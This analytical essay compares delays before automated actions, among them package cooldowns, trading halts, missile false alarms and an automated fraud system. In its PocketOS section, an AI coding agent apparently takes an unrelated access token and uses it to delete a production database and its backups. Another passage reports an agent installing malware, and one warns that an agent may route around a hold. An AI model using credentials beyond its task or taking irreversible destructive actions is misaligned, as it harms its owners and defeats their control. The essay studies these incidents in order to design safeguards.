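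In GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, product manager Carlin Cherry relies on a larger count, from a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The review is almost certainly daniakash's blog post *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which covers the same number of incidents over the same years and includes all four of Cherry's examples.

daniakash chose the incidents that developers were most likely to have heard of, and says that the result isn't a controlled study. For each one, daniakash estimated how long the malicious code was available and asked whether a seven-day wait would have outlasted it. The wait would have blocked 11 attacks, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight.

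GitHub's default is three days, which the review didn't test. Applying a three-day limit to daniakash's own estimates gives a less impressive result.

| Outcome | Seven-day wait | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 11 | 8 |
| Too close to tell | 0 | 2 |
| Exposure shortened | 2 | 3 |
| No difference | 8 | 8 |

The attack that moves from "blocked" to "shortened" used a fake component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The component was available for about five days in December 2022. One of the two close cases lasted "about three days", and the other lasted an unspecified number of days. Cherry claims only that a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived attacks, which is close to true by definition.

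The selection affects the count in both directions. Five of the 21 incidents did not involve a malicious package in a public registry. They include the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers tampered with a company's own build process, and Log4Shell, an accidental flaw in a legitimate package. If those five are excluded, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the remaining 16. Datadog also notes that no cooldown stops accidental flaws, because established releases already contain them.

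However, lists of famous attacks include only those that somebody has discovered, and the longer an attack stays hidden, the more likely a list is to omit it. Woodruff's count has the same bias, so neither source can show what share of all malicious releases a cooldown would stop.

Some of the times are also rough. For the August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software, daniakash gives about a day, while Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* gives four to five hours. For the XZ Utils backdoor, daniakash's figure of more than two years measures how long the attacker spent winning the maintainer's trust. The malicious releases were public for about five weeks. Neither correction changes the classification, since Nx would still have been blocked and XZ Utils would not.

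A cooldown may not have blocked the trivy-action attack, though daniakash counts it as blocked because it lasted about 12 hours. GitGuardian found cases in which Renovate replaced a project's copy of the code without changing the version number. A cooldown that checks the version's age would treat the new code as an old release.

A longer wait would catch a few more attacks. In 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc added code that damaged files on Russian and Belarusian computers. Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats* reports that, according to the software company JFrog, people discovered the problem after roughly eight days. A 14-day cooldown would therefore have worked, while a seven-day one would have ended about a day too soon. This contradicts daniakash's argument that no delay could have stopped the attack because the attacker was the trusted maintainer.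 JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* recommends waiting at least 14 days, which would have avoided every hijacking in its case study, though JFrog chose the cases.

### Why security fixes don't wait

Dependabot has offered an optional cooldown since July 2025. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) listed less "noise" from frequent updates as the first benefit. Security became the main argument later. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced on 14 July 2026 that Dependabot now waits until a release is at least three days old unless the project chooses another period or opts out.

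Cherry says a three-day delay is long enough to avoid most of these attacks without holding updates back longer than necessary. In her main example, from September 2025, a maintainer fell for a phishing message and an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages. The malicious versions were available for only two hours, but developers download these packages more than two billion times a week in total.

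Woodruff has acknowledged that three days is fairly short, but InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* (2026) quotes him as saying it should still give security scanners enough time. Other tools use different delays. According to Nesbitt, the security company Snyk waits a fixed 21 days before automatic upgrades, while gem.coop, a server for Ruby packages, holds new releases for 48 hours.

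The default covers only ordinary version updates, because delaying a security fix leaves a known weakness open. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot also overrides the cooldowns built into two JavaScript package managers when it installs such a fix. Otherwise, those cooldowns could still delay it.

The break-even condition shows why ordinary updates and security fixes need different treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ordinary update in 100,000 is malicious, that installing it would cost $1 million and that waiting three days avoids 90% of such updates. The wait then prevents $9 of expected harm per update, so it is worthwhile if getting a new feature or bug fix three days late costs less than $9, as it probably does for most updates. If waiting three days for a security fix gives attackers even a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the same $1 million loss, the expected cost of the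 wait is $1,000.

There is little real data on the harm from delaying fixes. Heffner cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that the average time attackers take to start exploiting a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to about five in 2023. On that average, attackers would start before a seven-day wait for a fix ended, and a three-day wait would use up more than half of the time defenders have. But Mandiant's average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, in all kinds of software, and most vulnerabilities in packages are never exploited. It therefore supports the exemption but doesn't measure how much harm a day's delay causes.

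Tanaka and colleagues cite research that links outdated packages to higher security risk, but the projects studied had usually fallen behind through neglect, often by much more than three days. They also cite evidence that developers sometimes install a faulty release and have to return to the old one. A short wait avoids some of that work, so delaying an ordinary update may even do more good than harm.

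Dependabot can recognise a security fix only if someone has published a warning about the vulnerability, so the exemption doesn't cover flaws that maintainers repair quietly. Those fixes have to wait like any other update. The package manager for the programming language Elixir narrows this gap by checking the version a project already uses. According to Nesbitt, it lifts the cooldown if that version has a security warning or its authors have withdrawn it.

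### Who uses a cooldown

Tanaka and colleagues studied the period from July 2025 to April 2026, when projects had a cooldown only if they chose one. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub projects, using stars as a rough measure of popularity, and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted a cooldown.

Two researchers independently read the messages and discussions around each adoption to learn the reason. They identified a reason in 92 cases, and 83 of those involved security. Six projects just wanted fewer proposals from Dependabot.

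In 43 cases, however, the immediate reason was a warning from a *linter*, a program that checks code or settings for known problems. Adopters could set separate cooldowns for different kinds of package, and in 244 cases they set a general delay. The most common length was seven days, used in 157 of those cases (64.3%). Tanaka and colleagues give the linter zizmor as their example, and according to Nesbitt, it warns by default about any cooldown shorter than seven days. Projects may therefore have chosen seven days more because of zizmor's default than because of their own view of the risk. Six projects or parts of projects later raised their delay from three or four days to seven, and none shortened it.

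No project gave up on cooldowns altogether. A few maintainers removed one, usually because it had stopped Dependabot from working or they suspected it had, and nearly all restored it later. Five projects exempted particular packages, for reasons that included trusting packages from their own organisation and needing quick fixes for cryptographic software.

Adopters typically had more contributors than other projects (a median of 360 versus 179) and received more proposals from Dependabot (54 versus 19), so a small project might behave differently. Adoption rose fastest in March and April 2026, possibly because of the axios attack, though Tanaka and colleagues didn't test this.

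The study measures how many projects adopted a cooldown, and has no data on attacks prevented. A researcher could come closer to measuring prevention by combining the study's data with GitGuardian's records. If Dependabot proposed the bad version of axios to many projects without a cooldown and to no projects with one, that would show the setting worked as intended that day. The comparison would still leave out projects whose developers installed axios by hand.

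That exception matters more as AI agents write more software. GitGuardian helped investigate a case in which an AI coding agent updated an experimental project's packages during an attack on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models. The update downloaded and ran the malware. The company's usual monitoring did not cover the project, and staff noticed only because a computer was under unusually heavy load. An agent can also bypass a cooldown by accident, for example if it installs a Python package with pip when the team has set the delay only in uv, another installer. GitGuardian recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager on a machine, including those nobody uses.

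### The five-second pause of May 2010

A trading halt also makes everyone wait, but there is usually no faulty software release to find. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulators of shares and futures, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

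Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then sold them rapidly to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, before the market had absorbed the earlier sales.

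By 2:45:27, the price of E-minis had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. In the last 15 seconds of that period, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell 1.7%.

One second later, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next order. The exchange's software triggered the pause because carrying out the waiting stop orders would have pushed the price outside a set range, not because of the fall in price alone. It stops trading before those orders run. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause, but nobody can complete a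 trade.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure had eased and buying interest had increased during the pause. They concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and allow orderly trading to return.

The original seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, while the price was rising. This suggests that the market recovered because buyers came back, which is what a halt is meant to achieve.

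It doesn't prove that the pause brought them back. The software stops trading only when prices are moving unusually fast, and an extreme fall that has exhausted most of the buyers may reverse without a pause once the price looks cheap. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without the five-second pause, so to estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare many similar falls, some with a pause and some without.

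The pause applied only to the futures, so individual shares offer a partial comparison. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares had switched off their automated systems to check whether the prices were real. The market stayed open, so sell orders were filled at whatever bids remained, and some shares traded for a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most share prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. without a common pause, so the recovery didn't require a halt. But the disorder lasted longer and did more damage than in the futures, partly because each firm had paused on its own, leaving sellers with fewer buyers. A halt avoids this by stopping buyers and sellers at the same time.

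### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% soon after lunch and trading paused. Within minutes of trading resuming, the total fall reached 7%, so the market closed. On 7 January, the same sequence took less than half an hour, and the pause made up about half of that time. The China Securities Regulatory Commission announced that evening that it would suspend the rule from the next day.

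The commission said the halts hadn't caused the fall but had made it worse through the magnet effect, and it gave this as a reason for withdrawing its own rule. Chen and Subrahmanyam's models predict this effect.

The speed of the second fall fits this explanation. The 15-minute halt gave investors time to realize that another drop of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Under US thresholds, the index would have to fall another six points, from 7% to 13%, before the next halt.

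But investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, a survey had shown weak manufacturing, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Investors might have sold heavily under any rule. Two days of halts are too few to separate the rule's effect from these other causes, but the 15-minute pause failed to calm the market both times.

### Halts in other markets

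In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt on four days. It did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them. After the halt on 16 March the index fell further and closed about 12% down, while on 18 March it recovered slightly and closed about 5% down. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. Its members make their money running these markets or trading in them, and it had only four halts to examine.

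Pauses in single shares are much more common, so they provide better evidence. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far too quickly. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) uses detailed Nasdaq order records to compare paused shares with similar ones that weren't paused.

They found that a pause tends to break a run of rising or falling prices and helps traders find a price that reflects the available information. But after a pause, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. The rule also changed how people traded when they expected a pause. These results agree with what Chen's team found in the futures market, and suggest that a halt can improve the next price and still make trading harder for a while.

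### What the two kinds of waiting need

Waiting to install a package gives scanners and researchers more time to find any malicious code in it. Because the package doesn't change during the wait, the chance of detection can only rise, even if most of the gain comes in the first day.

A fall in share prices may be a mistake or an accurate response to economic news, and unlike a software update, it can't be removed from a registry. A halt helps if the trouble is a temporary shortage of buyers, as it seems to have been in May 2010. Five seconds may then be enough, because automated traders can return almost immediately. If investors want to sell because they have less confidence in the economy, a longer halt mostly lets more sell orders build up.

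Before reopening trading, an exchange can check the waiting orders to see whether buyers have returned. At the end of a cooldown, a software tool can check whether anyone has withdrawn a release, but it has no comparable signal to show whether anyone has examined it.

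## Accident reports: acting too early and waiting too long

Investigators write accident reports because something went wrong, so the reports show how a delay can work or fail, but not how often. But they often record when events happened to the minute, and sometimes to a fraction of a second, so we can work out what a shorter or longer wait would have changed.

### Nuclear false alarms in 1979 and 1980

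In 1979 and 1980, American computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks several times. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and one launched from a submarine could arrive sooner. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the military used that time. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. If something looked suspicious, duty officers at four command posts held a conference call. If NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks, thought the threat might be real, a second kind of call brought in senior commanders. A third kind would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one by the time of the report.

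Unlike most accident reports, this one also counts the alarms that turned out to be harmless. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 calls about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America, about two a week. Only four alarms led to the second kind of call. The causes were a piece of rocket falling from orbit, test data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip.

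The first of the four appears to be the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. William Odom, a White House aide, heard that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. He later said he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass attack got into NORAD's live warning system by mistake. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, and its computers automatically passed the warning to other command posts. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for the president, forwarded by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at two other command posts noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because the data they received directly from satellites and radars showed no attack. Commanders conferred on a call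 and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. Fighter aircraft and an emergency airborne command post had taken off, but nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

The alarms of 1980 came instead from a faulty component. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The component began to replace some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to the president, gives the times for 3 June. SAC is the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers.

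| Time since the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen showed 2 missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC ordered bomber crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The commanders' call ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

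The officers suspected an error from the beginning. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The same fault had appeared on 28 May, but for only six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act on. It came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed an automatic check after the alarm of 3 June, but the check failed to stop the false message.

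### What a few minutes were worth

A system that launched missiles as soon as a screen showed an attack would have started a nuclear war in November 1979, and again the following May or June. In November, waiting six minutes was enough to prevent this. The result depended on the catch rate, which was high because officers could compare NORAD's message with data that reached them by another route. Without that other data, waiting would mostly have given them more time to look at the same false numbers.

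In these cases, the flight time of the missiles limited how long anyone could spend checking, much as the end of a hold does. They were not strictly holds, though, because no missile would have launched unless the president approved it.

The military also treated reversible and irreversible actions differently. SAC's crews started their engines within two minutes because bombers on the ground would be destroyed in a real attack, and an engine is easy to switch off. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, but SAC still changed its rule afterwards. The duty officer had been told to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. SAC now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with the direct data first. The direct data appeared on the same display boards, so this check added very little delay.

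The 3 June alarm also shows that after someone notices a mistake, the cancellation has to reach whoever is about to act before they act. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Its crew had begun preparing when the commanders' call started, and nobody stopped them in time.

A much longer wait would have been dangerous in a real attack. On 3 June, the commanders' call ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and a land-based missile takes slightly less time than that to arrive. If the United States had promised not to act until such a call ended, an enemy might have gained from striking first, which is the pre-emption argument.

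Officials disagreed about how close the country had come to disaster. Hart and Goldwater concluded that it had not been close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had corrected the computers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, says the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The Soviet leadership complained after the November alarm about the "extreme danger" of such errors, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

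Brown was confident that the safeguards would prevent an irreversible mistake, but he told the president that the June alarms had made him trust the computers less and that the situation was very serious. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that began amid a stream of false data. We can't see either danger in a record of alarms that turned out to be false. We also can't tell from that record how likely the officers were to mistake a false alarm for a real attack, because they recognized all of these as false.

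Afterwards, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and built a separate centre for testing software, away from the live system. It also gave its staff a display of what they were sending to everyone else. Without one in June 1980, they could not see the false numbers that had alarmed SAC. These changes made similar false alarms less likely and so lowered p, the probability that a warning is mistaken, instead of relying on someone to catch the mistake within minutes.

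### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow, had less information. Satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds rather than the flames of rocket engines.

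Much of the story depends on Petrov's own memory. In interviews after the Soviet Union collapsed, he gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he didn't fully trust the satellites, which were new. Radar on the ground showed nothing, but it could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch. He said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even.

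Petrov's reasoning about numbers would have misled the Americans, whose screens showed the hundreds or thousands of missiles expected in an all-out attack. A lack of radar contact is a more reliable clue, but only after enough time has passed for missiles to come within radar range. If Petrov had been required to answer in the first minute or two, he would have had to guess without it. A slightly longer wait would have raised the catch rate sharply, because the radar information arrived at a known time.

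This suggests making a hold on an automated action long enough to receive evidence from the slowest source that matters. A hold that ends just before radar can confirm or contradict the satellite data causes most of the harm of waiting and provides little of the benefit.

### PocketOS had no time to cancel

When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, there was no time to compare anything. Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, published about 30 hours later. He writes that on Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to order the deletion through Railway's API.

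Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. He had created the token to manage web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete data.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it describes what led to the action.

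Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Its customers are mostly car rental firms, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

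Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, so Crane's mistaken claim that the backups were gone was reasonable given what he could see.

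The two accounts agree that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, though only Crane's gives the nine-second figure. They disagree about access tokens. Crane says that every token gave complete access. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower ones, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

### What a hold would have changed at PocketOS

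Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so even a one-hour hold would probably have saved the database. Waiting would have done almost no harm, because nobody needed the volume deleted. Almost any hold would therefore have met the break-even condition, and the loss depended on the catch rate being zero.

Crane doesn't say how he noticed the deletion. If he noticed because the service had stopped working, a hold that left the database running would have removed that warning, and he would have had to rely on an email. A hold that takes the database offline but keeps the data is more likely to get someone's attention. It also turns every mistaken deletion into a short outage, but that does less harm than losing everything.

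Crane wants more than a delay. He argues that a destructive order should require a confirmation that an AI agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would protect even an owner who doesn't read warnings, since nothing would happen without an answer. But Abdelwahab says customers' scripts rely on the API to carry out orders immediately. If a script deletes old test volumes every night, a required confirmation would stop it until someone woke up to approve the deletion. With a hold, the script could continue and the volumes would be deleted two days later. Whether a confirmation or a hold is better depends on how often customers' scripts are meant to delete things.

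Railway has extended the dashboard's 48-hour hold to its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. A hold on the database alone would be little help to someone who deleted the backups and then discovered that the database was damaged.

The new hold delays deletion of a volume but not of the data inside it, so an agent with access to the database can still destroy that data at once. Two forum threads show this limit. In one, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. Railway replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because its safeguards protect against deleting the volume.

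The other thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows how a program might respond to a hold it doesn't recognise. A user, meirelon, deleted some volumes and saw that they were still listed. Thinking the deletions had failed, the user kept repeating them until Railway explained that the volumes were in their 48-hour wait. Repetition did no harm here, but an AI agent that mistakes a hold for a failure may look for another command that works immediately, and find a bypass its owner didn't know about. The system should therefore reply that it has accepted the deletion and will carry it out later.

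### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

People accused of fraud by Michigan's unemployment agency had far longer than ten minutes to object. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used software called MiDAS to compare claimants' records with information from employers. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for an answer. If the claimant didn't answer, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any staff member reviewing the case. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

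Many claimants never saw the questionnaire, so the hold did not help them. The agency often sent it to an online account that they had no reason to open once their benefits had ended, and some letters went to old addresses.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and concluded that about 93% were wrong. A larger review, finished in 2017, found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and in 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement therefore did not guarantee a correct decision. The difference between the two rates doesn't prove that human review halved the error rate, because staff may have handled different kinds of case.

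These error rates apply to findings that still stood after the ten days. Silence during a hold is evidence against a mistake only if people are checking. In Michigan, silence gave the agency almost no information about whether the accusation was right, yet the software treated it as a reason to find the person guilty.

In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), a federal appeals court allowed claimants to pursue their claim that officials had taken their property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard. In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. Both rulings came before any trial, so they decided what the claimants could sue for, not whether every allegation was true. Later in 2022, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

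A longer hold would have changed little, because a claimant who never opens the account is no more likely to object after 60 days than after ten. The agency could have caught more errors by checking that each person had received the notice, or by having someone examine the evidence whenever there was no reply. Waiting a few more weeks to collect a genuine debt would have cost the state little, while a false accusation could cost someone their tax refund or part of their wages.

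The high error rate was a bigger problem than the hold, though. When most of a system's decisions are wrong, its owner should stop making them automatically instead of relying on the accused to catch the errors.

### One second in Tempe

Automated driving software has much less time to decide than a government agency does. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what the software recorded.

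| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and could no longer steer around her, so a one-second hold began |
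| 0.2 | The hold ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took over, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber called the one-second hold "action suppression". The software was still in development and sometimes detected dangers that weren't there, and Uber worried that it would brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the danger and look for another path, or the operator would take control. Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these.

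For the break-even condition, the mistaken action was braking for a false alarm, which the operator was supposed to help catch. Here braking was correct, and the delay was very harmful because the car covered about 18 metres during that second.

### What an earlier response could have done

The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the hold began. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the software had started braking at once, as hard as these limits allowed, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes, and they can't show whether she would have survived.

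But removing the hold alone wouldn't have produced this result. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, leaving any emergency braking to the operator. The collision was unavoidable within those limits by the time the hold began, so without the hold, the same alarm and gentle slowing would have come one second earlier. The rule about what to do after the hold therefore mattered at least as much as the hold.

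The alarm also came too late to help the operator. It sounded at the end of the one-second hold in which she was supposed to take over, so she had to notice the danger without it. An alarm at the start would have made the hold more useful, though most people need more than a second to look up, understand what they see and brake.

The software had already lost far more time than this because it failed to recognise the danger, not because it was deliberately waiting. It detected the woman 4.4 seconds before the hold began but didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, and so lost the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. In a simulation by Uber, a later version of the software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began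 braking with more than four seconds left.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It did not name the hold as the probable cause. The operator looked up about a second before the impact. The report concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

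The report also lists contributing factors. Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to work. Arizona had not overseen the testing adequately. The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, and her blood contained drugs that can impair judgment. Separately, the NTSB criticised the rule against emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that Uber had increased the risk by switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

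This factory-fitted system could have responded without the operator or Uber's software, so it was the equivalent of the second data route that saved the Americans in 1979. Uber had disabled it because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar and worked with Volvo, the manufacturer, to set priorities between the systems so both could run together.

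Uber also removed the one-second hold and allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. It told the NTSB that these changes hadn't led to more false alarms. That is encouraging, but when testing resumed, the cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where false alarms may be rarer and needless braking is less dangerous than at 45 mph.

### Compound had to wait for its own repair

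In the Compound case, the same waiting period applied to a faulty change and to its repair. Compound is a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, run by programs on the Ethereum network. Each change to these programs requires a vote by holders of a token called COMP. The process takes about seven days, including two days between approval and execution. The wait gives people time to inspect a change and withdraw their money if they object.

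Compound also pays COMP to its users as a reward. On 29 September 2021, an update called Proposal 062 took effect and changed how the programs calculated these rewards. A small error in a comparison between two numbers let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that up to 280,000 COMP were at risk, worth roughly $80 million to $90 million at the time. One account collected about 91,000 COMP.

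The proposal had been public for a week before it took effect, and anyone could have read the code, but reviewers missed the error. The first problem was therefore the low catch rate. Since nobody tested the case that would have exposed the error, a second week might not have helped.

After that, the delay added to the harm. Compound had an emergency power to pause some functions immediately, such as new borrowing, but not reward payments. Leshner explained that nobody could stop those without going through the seven-day process. On 3 October, while the repair was still pending, someone triggered a routine function, open to anyone, that moved another 202,472.5 COMP from a reserve into the faulty program. This brought the total exposed to more than 480,000 COMP, or roughly $150 million. The repair, Proposal 064, took effect around 9 October. Some users returned what they had received, but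 the programs had no way to force them to.

A faster repair would have prevented only part of the loss. If Compound had been able to act within three days, it could have stopped the second sum from becoming available, but users had claimed much of the first within hours. A rushed repair could also have introduced another error, so there was still reason to review it carefully.

Compound could have kept the careful review and limited the loss by pausing reward payments immediately. Users who were owed rewards would have received them a week or two late, whereas overpaid tokens could be lost permanently. Someone would have needed the power to impose that pause without a vote, and could have misused that power to withhold rewards from honest users. Requiring a vote to extend the pause beyond a few days would have limited that danger while still giving the community time to check the repair.
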